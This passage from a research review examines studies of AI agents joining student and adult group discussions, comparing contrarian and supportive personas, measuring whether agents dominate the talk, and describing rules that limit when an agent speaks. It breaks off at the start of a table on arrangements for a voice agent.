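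Only 20.5% of students chose a different option after the discussion. Their first choice was the best predictor of whether they would change. Students who had wanted the car to choose at random were the most likely to change, and those who had wanted it to swerve were the least likely. The estimated chance of changing was 30% with a contrarian agent, 21% with a supportive one and 17% without an agent, but these estimates are too uncertain to tell whether the chances really differ. Neither type of agent made the students' written explanations measurably more complex.

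The low number of people who changed their minds in the moral discussion is not a failure, because changing one's mind is not the same as learning. But the discussion showed no advantage similar to the one the contrarian agent had in the survival exercise.

### One experiment or three?

*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study of 905 adults who did the survival exercise, discussed the car dilemma or invented a film plot. Much of this is probably the same experiment, so although the study seems to confirm both results, it is probably not fully independent evidence.

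The three papers share several authors, a rule for the agents' timing and a pilot test, including its average rating of 5.43 out of 7. The survival paper and the larger one also print nearly the same instructions for the agents. The numbers of participants are also close. The table counts people in groups with no agent or one agent, and for the survival study only those with a usable second ranking.

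| Condition | Survival study | Survival task in the 905-person study | Car dilemma study | Car dilemma in the 905-person study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 83 | 95 | 93 | 93 |
| Supportive agent | 60 | 60 | 58 | 61 |
| Contrarian agent | 60 | 60 | 66 | 61 |

None of the papers states whether they share participants. An overlap is very likely for the survival exercise. It is less certain for the car dilemma, because Jin and colleagues describe their participants as university students aged 18 to 27, while only 61 of the 905 adults gave "student" as their employment status. Some students with jobs may have chosen another category, but that may not explain the whole difference.

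It is safest to treat this as one experiment with three tasks. The larger study also reports that people gained more on the survival exercise with a contrarian agent, but this should not count as a second success.

### The social cost of a contrarian

The larger study adds new evidence on how it feels to work with these agents. After the chat, participants answered seven questions about psychological safety, meaning the sense that members can take a risk, admit a mistake or ask for help without others holding it against them. Two raters scored each group's discussion for how well members shared ideas, engaged with each other and moved towards a conclusion.

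Yan and colleagues write in their summary that contrarian personas "consistently undermined" both, but the averages for each task are much less consistent. The next table shows how groups with two people and one agent differed from human-only groups, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks differences that the paper reports as significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Task and persona | Psychological safety | Discussion quality | Individual improvement |
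|---|---|---|---|
| Film plot, contrarian | −0.67* | −0.86* | −0.03 |
| Film plot, supportive | +0.15 | +0.59* | +0.34 |
| Car dilemma, contrarian | −0.07 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| Car dilemma, supportive | +0.35 | +0.66 | +0.13 |
| Survival exercise, contrarian | −0.31 | −0.04 | +0.85* |
| Survival exercise, supportive | 0.00 | +0.73 | +0.39 |

The large drops that the paper reports for these groups come only from the film plot task. In the other two tasks, discussion quality hardly changed with a contrarian agent, and psychological safety fell less than half as much. The differences between tasks are not reliable after correction, so we can't yet conclude that a contrarian is harmless in a ranking exercise. The supportive agent's effect on discussion quality was more consistent, at 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations in every task.

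The film plot may have suffered most because a story grows when someone accepts an odd idea and adds to it, so an agent that dismisses the idea leaves the group with less to work on. In a ranking exercise, by contrast, an objection to where the compass is ranked can bring the group closer to the answer.

The quality scores also partly reflect the agents' instructions. Raters gave low marks when members dismissed each other's ideas and top marks when the group reached a clear, well-reasoned consensus. The contrarian agent had instructions to dismiss suggestions and interrupt consensus, while the supportive agent had instructions to build it. The raters didn't know which group chats included an agent, so they presumably counted its messages like anyone else's. The people in contrarian groups may therefore have discussed the film as well as those in other groups and still received a lower score.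 The safety ratings are more convincing because they come from the participants. In the film task, the median rating was 35 out of 49 with a contrarian agent and about 40 with a supportive one.

In the survival exercise, supportive groups had the best-rated discussions, but people in contrarian groups improved most. A teacher who judged the agents by how well the discussion went would have chosen the supportive one.

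Some participants also worked alone with two agents. In the survival exercise, people with two supportive agents improved by 0.62 standard deviations more than people in human-only groups, and this difference remained significant after correction. These groups had no contrarian, so disagreement is unlikely to explain the difference. People improved more on average with every combination of agents than without any, but the differences for combinations other than two supportive agents or a single contrarian could be due to chance. All the groups with agents had access to a language model's knowledge of winter survival, which again suggests that people improved at least partly because the agents told them useful things.

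### Five weeks instead of ten minutes

*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 teams of undergraduates (48 students) through five weeks of a course at a US university. A single ten-minute chat among strangers would have measured only first impressions. Each week, each team spent about ten minutes solving a problem in a chat with Alex Ivy, an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In nine teams, Alex was a "Cognitive Agent", which asked what-if questions when the team agreed too quickly and raised the interests of people the team had overlooked. In the other eight, Alex was a "Supportive Agent", which invited quiet members to contribute and pointed out ideas the team had not acknowledged.

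This supportive role is narrower than the one in the survival exercise, where the supportive agent proposed rankings. Alex was not allowed to suggest solutions or evaluate ideas, so the Supportive Agent was close to a facilitator. The Cognitive Agent was closer to a peer who questions others' thinking.

Students rated the Supportive Agent less helpful in every session that Nixon and colleagues analysed. In recorded reflections, some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Students also rated an agent higher in sessions when it wrote more, so the ratings may partly reflect how much it contributed rather than how useful each contribution was.

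Their view of the teamwork developed differently. Each week, students rated whether members had combined different ideas, built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements. Teams with the Supportive Agent gave lower ratings than the other teams at first but higher ratings by the end, and positive words in the students' reflections followed the same pattern. After the first session alone, the Cognitive Agent would have seemed better for teamwork as well as more helpful.

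The Supportive Agent may have gradually involved more members. But Nixon and colleagues found that teams that rated their agent least helpful tended to improve most, so students may have bonded over their irritation with it. With only 17 teams, the researchers could not separate the two explanations.

The result is also harder to interpret because Nixon and colleagues changed the software after the first session, relaxing the constraints on both agents and altering how the agents decided when to write. They argue that this does not affect the comparison because both agents changed at the same time. But the change could have helped one role more than the other, especially an agent that had been allowed to contribute so little. They also excluded the third session because of a technical fault, leaving only one session before the change and three after it.

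The study had no human-only teams and did not test learning, so the crossover concerns how students felt about working together. It is still a useful comparison of a peer-like role and a facilitator-like one. Students valued the agent that engaged with the content. Similarly, the children in Liu and colleagues' workshops took up Blue's ideas when it was an engineer but often ignored it when it was a moderator. An agent that only encourages others to speak may help a team without its members crediting it, and they may be tempted to switch it off before the benefits appear.

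### Disagreeing without dismissing

Earlier research on human groups, which the larger study cites, also supports including a challenger. It found that dissent can improve problem-solving when a problem has a demonstrably correct answer, but can make members feel less safe when nobody manages it. Asterhan's point that arguing to win inhibits learning helps explain why dissent can have both effects. An objection is much more useful when it gives others something to answer than when its purpose is to beat them.

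By this standard, the contrarian persona is a poor model of constructive disagreement. It can start the cycle of objection and response that Leitão described, but its instructions require it to stay in character at all times and never direct it to change its mind when someone else makes a better case.

Suppose Kevin ranks the compass first. A blunt contrarian might reply, "nah, compass is useless". A more constructive challenger would write, "I don't see how it helps if we don't know where we are. Which way would you walk?" Only the second reply gives a reason and leaves the next step to Kevin. If Stuart then points out that the empty lighter still sparks, the constructive challenger should say that this has changed its ranking. That would show both students that changing your mind is a normal part of the exercise.

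The Cognitive Agent in the five-week study came closest to this, raising questions and missing perspectives without lecturing or giving final answers. Students consistently found it more helpful than the encouraging alternative, but the comparison does not show that it helped more than having no agent, or that its manner was the reason. An experiment could separate the effects of disagreement and rudeness by using two agents that make the same objections, one politely and one dismissively. If people improved equally with both but felt less safe with the rude one, designers could keep the challenge and drop the bluntness without reducing the improvement.

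### Matching the role to the task, learner and stage

The evidence for a challenger is strongest for problems with a checkable answer, when learners start out knowing little. Even then, a source of knowledge might have worked as well. For value-laden questions, the evidence favours a supportive agent if the aim is to get learners to explain or qualify their claims, but such an agent has not been shown to improve their judgement. For creative work, there is good reason to avoid a dismissive contrarian. A supportive agent was associated with better-rated discussions of the film plot, but individuals' own plots did not reliably improve.

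Much less is known about which learners benefit. The experiments compared average results and did not report whether a persona worked differently for confident and hesitant people. For example, a challenge that makes Kevin think may confirm Stuart's suspicion that it is safer to say nothing. Nearly all the participants were adults, and in the short chats they were strangers who could leave after ten minutes. A 12-year-old who will sit next to the same classmates tomorrow has more to lose from being contradicted in front of them. In the five-week study, students' initial trust in AI did not predict how helpful they found the agent, so asking learners about their attitudes may not be a good way to assign roles.

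The evidence on timing is thinner still because every agent kept its role throughout. Jin and colleagues suggest using a supportive agent when claims lack reasons and a contrarian one when a group agrees too soon. This is sensible, but nobody in these studies tried switching between the two. The survival exercise offers one clue about when to challenge. Everyone had ranked all twelve items alone before the contrarian agent wrote its first message, so each person had a view to defend or revise. If the agent had objected to the lighter before Stuart had thought about it, he might simply have accepted the agent's idea.

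## Does the agent dominate the discussion?

Whatever its role, an agent takes up time in the discussion. Kevin and Stuart have ten minutes, and while they are reading Bob's messages they aren't writing their own. In live chats between two people and an agent, the agent tends to send about as many messages as each person but to write far more words. Researchers have reached different conclusions about how this affects the people in the group, partly because they measure dominance in different ways.

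### Turns, words and ideas

A member can have an outsized share of the turns, the words, or the ideas the group adopts, and these shares can differ. Suppose each member of the survival chat sends four messages, but Bob's are 40 words long and the others' only eight. Bob has taken a third of the turns and written 71% of the words. If Kevin and Stuart then ignore his list and put the lighter first because Stuart argued for it, Bob has had no influence on the top of the ranking. Conversely, Bob might settle the most important item by writing only "lighter first, it still sparks".

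Researchers often summarise turns or words with the Gini coefficient. They take the difference between each pair of members, add up these differences, and divide by the number of members times the group's total:

G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (n × Σ xᵢ)

Here, xᵢ is one member's word count, n is the number of members, and the sum in the numerator includes each pair of members once. Participation equality is 1 − G.

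In the survival exercise that Yan and colleagues ran with adults, the supportive agent wrote a median of about 180 words. The people in its groups sent a median of 12 messages each, with about 10 words per message. That gives roughly 119 words per person, though multiplying medians only approximates the total. A typical group of two people and the agent would then write 418 words, 43% of them from the agent. The agent's word count differs from each person's by 61 and the two people's counts are equal, so the differences add up to 122. Dividing by 3 × 418 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.097, and participation equality is 0.90.

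One member wrote 50% more than either of the others, yet the score was 0.90, close to the 1 that would mean perfect balance. With three members, the score equals one minus two thirds of the gap between the largest and smallest shares, so the gap of about 15 percentage points here lowers it by only 0.1.

The score also doesn't show who talks most. In human-only groups, that may be Kevin in one group and Stuart in the next. In mixed groups, it could be the agent every time, and the average equality would be the same.

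### No loss of equality in the survival exercise

Yan and colleagues found no reliable difference in participation equality between human-only groups (median 0.871), groups with a supportive agent (0.890) and groups with a contrarian agent (0.881). They conclude that the agents "did not dominate or suppress human contributions".

There is good evidence that the agents did not suppress people's contributions. People sent a median of 10 messages in human-only groups, 12 with a supportive agent and 11 with a contrarian one, and message length did not differ reliably either.

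The claim that the agents did not dominate is much weaker. It is unclear whether the equality score counts the agent. The formula covers all of a group's members, but Yan and colleagues write that they calculated their indices for the human participants. If the score includes the agent, one would expect a value near 0.9 when the agent writes over 40% of the words, as the example shows. If it leaves the agent out, it only compares the two people and cannot show whether the agent dominated. It would also make the mixed groups look more equal, because the lowest possible score is 0.5 for two people and 0.33 for three.

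On either reading, the agent usually wrote more than anyone else in the group. It sent about a third of the messages (10 or 11), but its messages averaged 16 to 18 words, while people's averaged 9 or 10. By the same rough calculation, a contrarian agent wrote nearly half of all the words.

The agent's words added to what each person would have written anyway. But the agent took the place of a third person, who would have written about 108 words, judging by the human-only groups. As a result, the group had more to read, but people wrote less of it.

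### Even turns and uneven words on the moon

The imbalance was much larger in classroom experiments at a US university. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) analysed chats by 179 undergraduates in 37 mixed and 37 human-only teams. The students had 20 minutes to rank 15 items salvaged after an imagined emergency landing, either on the moon or in a cold, remote place on Earth. Each mixed team had two students and a GPT-4 agent instructed to be friendly, share insights and keep its replies short.

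Choi and Nixon (2026), in *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction*, also compare 37 mixed and 37 human-only teams, with the same time limit and a similar agent. They name a slightly different model, GPT-4o, and mention only the moon task. The two papers very likely share most or all of their data, although the researchers do not say so. It is therefore safest to count them as one experiment analysed twice.

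Choi and Nixon measure inequality with a version of the Gini coefficient that runs from 0 to 1 for a group of any size. For three members, it equals the gap between the largest and smallest shares. (The formula as printed lacks a factor of two and could not exceed 0.5 for a group of three, so the reported values must include it.)

| Inequality of | Human-only teams | Mixed teams | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
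| Turns | 0.28 | 0.20 | Not significant (p = 0.06) |
| Words | 0.39 | 0.64 | Significant (p < 0.005) |

Mixed teams were at least as balanced as human-only teams in number of turns, but not in number of words. The average gap in word share between the most and least talkative members of a mixed team was 64 percentage points, which is the gap when an agent writes 76% of the words and two students write 12% each. On the equality scale used in the survival exercise, mixed teams would score about 0.57 and human-only teams 0.74.

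Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern. On average, the agent sent 23 messages per session with about 31 words each, while each student on its team sent 17 messages with about eight words each. The agent therefore contributed about 40% of the messages and 72% of the words. (The paper's table appears to swap the agents' and students' message lengths, but the text makes clear that the agents wrote the longer messages.)

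Students in mixed teams also sent fewer messages than students in human-only teams (17 compared with 22). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08) and may be due to chance, but it is less reassuring than the survival exercise about whether people write as much with an agent in the group as without one.

### Talking most and adding least

Long messages would matter less if they were full of new ideas. Choi and colleagues checked whether they were using Group Communication Analysis, which represents the meaning of each message as numbers and calculates how similar it is to earlier messages. If Bob writes three times that the group needs warmth, his messages are very similar and add little new.

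The agents scored 0.24 for similarity to their own earlier messages, three times their human teammates' 0.08. They scored lower for newness (0.45 compared with 0.58), and their messages conveyed far less information for their length. In the transcripts, Choi and colleagues found agents proposing ways to sort the items, setting priorities and repeatedly asking whether everyone agreed, while students often answered with a few words of assent.

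The agents also misread informal remarks. When one team finished and a student wrote "fire", meaning that they had done well, the agent replied that fire cannot burn on the moon without oxygen. The student had to explain the slang. GPT-4 is an old model by now, and newer ones handle slang better, but that alone would not stop an agent from repeating the plan.

### Whose ideas did the teams take up?

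An agent that writes most of the words could still have little influence if nobody responds to its ideas. Choi and Nixon tried to measure influence in two ways. The first measures how similar each message is to those written by other members among the next four messages. It then subtracts the message's similarity to randomly chosen messages from elsewhere in the same chat, because some overlap is inevitable when everyone is discussing the same items. The second counts phrases of agreement, such as "good idea", in the next three messages and gives more weight to those that come sooner.

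Teams took up the students' ideas more than the agent's on both measures. Similarity scores were 0.11 for students and 0.05 for agents, and agreement scores were 0.84 for students and 0.25 for agents. This seems to contradict the impression that the agent was in charge.

However, when Choi and Nixon had a language model write chats in which the other members ignored one speaker's ideas, neither measure clearly identified that speaker. A reply such as "the compass doesn't matter" counts as uptake because it resembles the idea it rejects. The word "yeah" can count as agreement even when it only shows that someone is listening.

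A further problem in a mixed team is that both Kevin and the agent, Bob, can take up Stuart's proposal of the lighter, while only the two students can take up Bob's. If Bob habitually opens with "great point", Stuart's score rises even though no person has endorsed his idea. Choi and Nixon observe that the agents often praised the students and that the students rarely returned the praise, so the students' higher scores may partly reflect the agents' politeness.

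An agent can also be influential when its measured uptake is low. Choi and Nixon suggest that students may have accepted the agent's contributions without much discussion. If Bob posts a complete ranking and the others copy it into the answer form, he has decided the outcome, but the chat shows almost no uptake. To find out whose ideas prevailed, researchers would need to go beyond these measures and compare each member's proposals with the team's final ranking.

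### Less talk between the humans?

An agent could also dominate by drawing replies that people would otherwise give each other. If Kevin answers Bob instead of Stuart, Kevin writes as much as before, but Stuart gets less of a response. *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, July 2026) looked for this effect in 16 mixed teams and 17 human-only teams of undergraduates. The study comes from the same university group as the moon analyses.

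The consultant Graffius (2026) describes the study's design and results in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*. Each team had 18 minutes in a text chat to discuss a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. Mixed teams had two students and an agent called Clever Lamarr, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model. The agent talked most, repeated itself most and added the least new information, as the agents did in the survival tasks.

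Students in mixed teams also responded less to one another than students in human-only teams, and they reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status. The more the agent dominated a team's chat, the less valued the students felt. These differences appeared almost from the start. Graffius reports their direction but not their size.

The drop in students' responses to each other could be due to the agent or to having one fewer student, because the agent took a student's place. Students in mixed teams had only one other person to respond to, instead of two. According to Graffius, the researchers used per-student measures to reduce this problem but could not remove it. A third condition with two students and no agent would help separate the two explanations. If those students responded to each other as much as students in human-only teams do, the agent would be the more likely cause.

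The link between the agent's dominance and students' feelings is also only a correlation. The agent's talk may contribute to a bad discussion, but the agent may also fill the chat because the students are already withdrawn. To separate these effects, researchers would have to randomly assign teams to a talkative or quiet version of the same agent. Graffius also notes that the mixed teams included only three men, so the study offers little evidence on whether men and women react differently.

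Choi and colleagues did not find the same loss in the moon and winter survival chats, where students in mixed and human-only teams did not differ reliably in how much they responded to others or prompted responses. But these scores appear to count the agent as one of the others, so students who answered the agent more and each other less could still get the same score. Students in mixed teams did use more social language (12.6% of their words, compared with 9.6% in human-only teams), which Choi and colleagues interpret as a shift towards a more social role while the agent organised the task.

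Asking students whether the agent was useful would not reveal this kind of loss. In the five-week course, students rated their agent as more helpful when it wrote more.

### An agent that fills silences

The clearest evidence in the other direction comes from *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026), which studied slower and much larger discussions. In November 2026, 221 undergraduates on a marketing course shared Thanksgiving memories and traditions in online threads over four days. They were split into nine threads of about 25 students. Three threads had no agents, three had four generic agents each, and three had four agents each with personas based on the writing styles of real Reddit users. After every two student comments, the software picked one of the four agents and gave it a chance to respond.

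In the threads without agents, 63% of participants never received a reply. This fell to 27% with generic agents and 21% with persona agents. The students' comments also became more varied, as their average similarity fell from 0.40 to about 0.30 with either type of agent.

If replies from agents count, much of the first result follows from the design. If 25 students each comment once, the agents get 12 turns. If they use each turn to reply to a different student chosen at random, they would reach about half of the students whom nobody else had answered. The share without a reply would fall from 63% to about a third, even if the students wrote no extra replies. The actual figures are lower, but agents that preferred unanswered comments could produce them too. A reply from an agent may still be valuable, especially to a student who would otherwise get none, but it does not show that the students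 talked more to each other.

The increase in variety is more interesting because it concerns only what the students wrote. If the agents had dominated the discussion, that variety would probably have fallen. One possible reason for the increase is that many first comments answer the prompt in similar ways, mentioning turkey and relatives, while a question about one family's recipe introduces a new topic. The generic agents often asked questions, while the persona agents more often told stories about personal experiences, which a language model has to invent.

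Each condition had only three threads, so one unusual conversation could change the averages a lot. The platform also assigned each new arrival to the thread with the fewest participants rather than at random. The result is promising but needs to be repeated with many more threads.

The variety did not come from the agents' own ideas. In a separate simulation, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-5.2 agents continue real Reddit discussions. The average similarity between comments was 0.54 for generic agents and 0.46 for persona agents, compared with 0.23 for the original human comments. Agents also added less new content in the survival and rescue chats. In the Thanksgiving threads, they seem to have been useful mainly for what they prompted students to write.

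### Why the results differ

The four discussions differ in almost everything that could affect dominance.

| Discussion | Members | Time | Control over the agent's talk | People's talk, compared with no agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival exercise (Yan and colleagues) | Two adults, one agent | 10 minutes, live | A timer, and at most three messages in a row | About as much per person |
| Moon and winter survival (Choi and colleagues) | Two students, one agent | 20 minutes, live | An instruction to write short replies | Possibly fewer messages |
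| Mountain rescue (Graffius) | Two students, one agent | 18 minutes, live | At most 50 tokens (word fragments) per message | Less response to one another |
| Thanksgiving (Chakraborty and colleagues) | About 25 students, four agents | Four days, delayed | One turn after every two student comments | More varied |

The timer in the survival exercise helps explain why the agent took a fair share of the turns. About every 25 seconds, the agent had a 50% chance of writing a message, which works out at around 12 messages in ten minutes however much the others wrote. But the timer does not explain the difference in words, because the agents in the moon and winter chats did not take many more turns than their teammates either. Their messages were nearly twice as long, and they wrote about 35 words a minute, compared with 18 in the survival exercise.

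The students' teams were also less balanced than the groups of paid adults, even without an agent. The gap between the most and least talkative members averaged 39 percentage points among the students, while the median equality score implies a gap of about 19 points among the adults. An agent that joins an uneven group may make an already quiet student harder to notice.

Whether an agent's reply takes the place of a human one depends on group size. In a group of three, each person has two possible responders. If one of them is an agent, only one person is left to give a human reply, and the group has one pair of humans instead of three. Adding agents to a thread of 25 students doesn't remove anyone. Most participants in the thread were getting no reply, so an agent could often respond without displacing a human.

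A long message from the agent also disrupts a delayed discussion less than a live one. In a live chat, Bob's 31 words push Stuart's short remark up the screen, and by the time Kevin has read them, the group may have moved on to the next item. In a thread that stays open for four days, Stuart's comment is still there in the evening, and Kevin can skip Bob's comment and reply to Stuart's.

The tasks may matter just as much. Students sharing Thanksgiving memories don't have to agree on anything, so they can ignore an agent without consequences. A team that has to submit one ranking needs to deal with every member's proposals, including those an agent keeps repeating. None of these researchers varied group size, timing or task separately, so we can't tell which matters most. The evidence that agents crowd people out also comes largely from one university group and from older or smaller models,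 while the survival exercise used the more capable GPT-5.

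## What keeps an agent from talking too much?

A chat model replies to every message it receives. That works in a one-to-one conversation, where nobody else is waiting to answer, but in a group the model's replies fill the chat. If Bob, the agent in the survival exercise, replied each time Kevin or Stuart wrote, it would send half of all the messages and, at the message lengths recorded in that exercise, write nearly two thirds of the words.

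Under the opposite rule, the agent replies only when someone addresses it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, analysed group chats in which only about 5% of messages addressed a particular person. At that rate, Kevin and Stuart would write one or two such messages in ten minutes, possibly none of them to Bob. An agent like this can't dominate, but it also can't object to a mistake unless someone asks it about the mistake.

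Designers need a rule for when the agent stays silent. Some build the rule into the agent, and others give the group a control, such as a button or a separate room. Most tests of these measures looked at whether people liked the agent or whether it spoke at the right moment. Very few could show that a measure reduced the agent's share of the talk.

### A random timer and a cap

The simplest rule for limiting an agent's messages ignores what people write. For example, in the survival exercise, Yan and colleagues used a timer that gave the agent a 50% chance of sending a message about every 25 seconds. With 24 checks in ten minutes, the agent would send 12 messages on average, and almost always between 7 and 17.

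But the timer guarantees a number of messages, not a share of the chat. If Kevin and Stuart wrote only six messages between them, Bob's 12 would be two thirds of the chat. If they wrote 48, the same 12 would be a fifth. The agent therefore takes its largest share in the quietest groups, where it is most likely to crowd someone out.

Yan and colleagues also capped the agent at three messages in a row without a human one. With only this cap, Bob could send three messages, wait for Kevin to type "ok", and send three more. Bob would then write 75% of the messages and, at the lengths in this exercise, about 84% of the words. The timer was the main limit. People wrote a message roughly every 25 seconds, so the agent would seldom have reached the cap. The cap matters mainly when everyone else has gone quiet.

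Jin and colleagues, who used the same timer and cap for the car dilemma, advise practitioners to cap consecutive AI turns to prevent dominance. The advice is reasonable, but neither experiment tested it, because every agent in both followed the same timing rules.

The timer also makes the agent less helpful, because it runs the same way even when someone asks the agent a direct question. Under the published rule, Stuart would wait about 38 seconds on average for Bob to answer a question. One time in eight, Bob would still not have replied after three checks, or about a minute, and by then the group may be discussing the canvas. Bob might also post a message while Stuart is still working out what to say.

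Neither the timer nor the cap limits message length, although the imbalance between agents and people has been much larger in words than in messages. A word budget would address this more directly, for example by letting the agent write only while its total was at or below the average of the other members. In the survival exercise, such a budget would have cut about a third of the supportive agent's text. It is unclear whether learners would be better off. People improved most with the contrarian agent, which wrote nearly half of its group's words, and shorter messages might have contained less of whatever helped them.

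### Inner Thoughts: speaking only with something to say

Liu and colleagues wanted an agent to write when it had something to contribute. They first tested an older idea, in which a model predicts who will speak next and the agent writes when the model picks it. GPT-4o predicted the next speaker correctly 70% of the time when a message addressed a particular person, but only 12% of the time, about the same as guessing, when anyone could reply. Asking the model to reason first raised the 12% to only 19%. GPT-4o is now an old model, but a better one would face the same difficulty, because an open remark such as "it'll be freezing tonight" does not determine who answers it.

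People decide whether to speak based partly on thoughts that others can't see. To study those thoughts, Liu and colleagues had 24 people chat in groups of three, then go back through the conversation and explain at each point why they had written something or held back. Participants mentioned relevance most often, 77 times. They mentioned balance 33 times, saying they had held back to leave room for others or had tried to draw in a quiet member.

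The resulting method, Inner Thoughts, turns eight such considerations into criteria for the agent. The messages and scores in the last column below are invented.

| Step | What the software does | In the survival chat |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Starts a cycle after each new message or ten seconds of silence | Kevin writes, "Lighter's empty, forget it" |
| Retrieval | Finds related memories and earlier unspoken thoughts | An earlier thought about making sparks |
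| Candidate thoughts | Drafts quick reactions and more considered thoughts | "Fair enough" and "An empty lighter still sparks" |
| Rating | Weighs reasons for and against speaking, then scores each thought from 1 to 5 | 2.4 and 4.2 |
| Turn prediction | Decides whether the turn is open or belongs to one member | Open to anyone |
| Threshold | Compares the best score with a set minimum | 4.2 exceeds 3.59, so Bob writes |

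The rating combines a language model's judgement with the time since the agent last spoke:

score = 1.02ˢ × Σ r × p(r)

Here, r is a rating from 1 to 5, p(r) is the probability the model gives that rating, and s is the number of steps since the agent's last contribution. If the model gives 3 and 4 equal probability, the score starts at 3.5. After ten silent steps, the multiplier is about 1.22 and the score is 4.3. A thought that scored too low earlier can therefore pass the threshold because the agent has been quiet. This keeps the agent from dropping out of the conversation, but it also pushes it to speak when the group is managing well without it.

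The turn prediction matters most for learners. If Kevin asks, "Stuart, what would you do with the lighter?", the agent stays silent unless its best thought scores above a separate threshold for interruptions. That leaves Stuart time to answer, which the random timer doesn't do. If someone addresses the agent, it gives its best thought whatever its score. On an open turn with no thought above the threshold, it may still post a quick reaction, with a probability the designer sets.

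The ten-second trigger is less suited to learning. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the agent responds to a pause by considering whether to suggest a new topic. Ten seconds of silence may be awkward in a chat about weekends, but it may mean that people are thinking when a group is working on a hard problem.

In the main test, Liu and colleagues generated 100 casual conversations of 15 turns, each between four AI participants. Half used Inner Thoughts, and half used next-speaker prediction with a fixed persona. Ten people compared pairs of conversations and preferred Inner Thoughts 82% of the time. The two systems differed in what the agents said as well as when they said it, so timing alone may not explain the preference. No people took part in the conversations, so the test also couldn't show whether the method leaves people more room to speak.

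A smaller study did involve live chats. Six pairs of people talked with an agent on Slack about hobbies, travel and weekends. Each pair tried three settings, with ten minutes for each.

| Setting | Chance of a quick reaction when no thought passes the threshold | People who liked it best |
|---|---|---|
| Non-stop chatter | 70% | 4 |
| Active contributor | 20% | 6 |
| Selective participant | None | 2 |

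The selective participant also had a higher threshold than the active contributor, 4.09 compared with 3.59. Seven of the 12 rated it the worst. One said that it answered enthusiastically when someone addressed it "but was otherwise disengaged". An agent quiet enough to leave room for others may therefore seem uninterested. These were social chats, though, where a silent member adds little, and students with a problem to solve might mind a quiet agent less.

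The study measured impressions rather than how much of the talking each participant did, so it does not show that a higher threshold reduces dominance. Liu and colleagues report that they set the thresholds by trial and error, and that the agent sometimes missed useful openings because it underrated its own thoughts and at other times interrupted too abruptly. SAGE's three classmate agents also draft private thoughts and speak only above a threshold, so they probably have the same trade-off between missed help and unwanted talk.

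### Jarvis: letting people correct themselves first

Jarvis, a voice agent for video meetings, has a much narrower reason to speak. In *Jarvis*, Oh, Hiraki and colleagues (2026) give it a document before the meeting, and it volunteers a remark only when the group lacks a fact from the document, or gets one wrong, and does not correct this within a few turns. Oh and colleagues point out that a spoken remark takes time from everyone, while people can skim or skip a chat message.

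After each turn, Jarvis uses one language model to look for a missing or incorrect fact and another to check whether the group has already resolved an earlier problem. Ordinary code keeps a list of open problems. By default, Jarvis has to detect the same problem twice before it prepares a response. It then waits for about two seconds of silence before speaking. It is meant to stop if someone talks over it for half a second, and it did so in 51 of 54 test interruptions.

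Suppose Jarvis had a survival handbook and joined Kevin and Stuart. Kevin says the empty lighter is useless, and Jarvis records a possible error. If Stuart replies that it still makes sparks, Jarvis removes the error from its list and says nothing. If Stuart gives in and Kevin repeats that the lighter should go last, Jarvis corrects him and gives the page number. The students have had the first chance to correct each other, which is often the reason for putting them in a group.

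Oh and colleagues tested Jarvis on artificial discussions of 180 research papers, with 4,320 planted events in 50,400 turns. It responded to 91% of the questions that the speakers left unanswered and 77% of the errors they left uncorrected. When the speakers answered their own question or corrected their own error, it stayed silent 97% of the time.

Without the rule that lets people go first, the rate at which Jarvis stayed silent on self-corrected errors fell to 16%, and in 80% of cases it spoke before the speakers had corrected themselves. This comparison is the best evidence that a rule can prevent unnecessary talk, because it tested the same agent with and without the rule. It does not measure the agent's share of the talk. The artificial speakers also always corrected themselves two turns after the error, whereas real students may need longer or may never notice the error.

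Jarvis stayed silent on 169 of 1,800 unanswered questions and 166 of 720 uncorrected errors. It missed 44 of those errors because it waited for a second sign of the error and never returned to it. Most of the others were facts that belonged to a different paper, which Jarvis could not check because it had no copy.

In a live study, 23 people joined 14 Zoom sessions to discuss a paper with a member of the research team, who made deliberate mistakes. Transcripts showed 223 errors and questions that Jarvis could have reacted to. It acted on 155, people resolved 19 first, and 49 remained unresolved. The study had no sessions without the agent, so we can't tell how many of those 155 issues people would have resolved themselves with more time. Waiting for two detections may not give learners enough time to do so.

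Jarvis spoke unprompted 134 times, about ten times per session or roughly once every five minutes. The rate for the agents in the survival exercise was about once a minute. Fourteen of the 23 participants thought Jarvis spoke about the right amount, five thought it spoke too much and four too little.

Oh and colleagues also varied how long Jarvis waited. Jarvis intervened 40 times when it could respond to the first sign of a problem and 20 times when it had to wait for three signs. Waiting longer may have halved the interruptions, but the comparison is weak because the setting with the longer wait always came last and the number of mistakes could vary. Participants' ratings did not clearly favour either setting.

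In another setting, Jarvis raised a virtual hand and waited for permission to speak. Ten participants preferred this, five preferred that Jarvis speak directly, and eight said it depended. The median wait for permission was 6.5 seconds, but a tenth of the waits exceeded 50 seconds, and nine contributions expired after a minute without a response. One participant described repeated correction in front of others as "a little embarrassing". A raised hand lets the group decide whether a correction is worth hearing despite the embarrassment.

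Jarvis is a source of knowledge rather than a peer with its own view, and it supplies the answer as soon as it steps in. That is useful in a meeting, but in a lesson, learners may be meant to find the missing fact themselves. A peer agent could keep the waiting rule, then ask a question instead of giving the answer. Jarvis would also have nothing to contribute to the car dilemma, because no document settles it.

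### A seat at the table, at the edge or in another room

The other approach is to let the group control the agent. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 18 pairs of friends, colleagues or partners who held video discussions with Lisa, a voice agent running on GPT-4o. The pairs advised a fictional school on pizzas for its annual celebration, a course on global citizenship and the layout of a school on Mars. Each discussion lasted about 12 to 15 minutes and used a different arrangement.

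| Arrangement | Lisa's place | How Lisa could take part | What pairs usually did |
|---|---|---|---|
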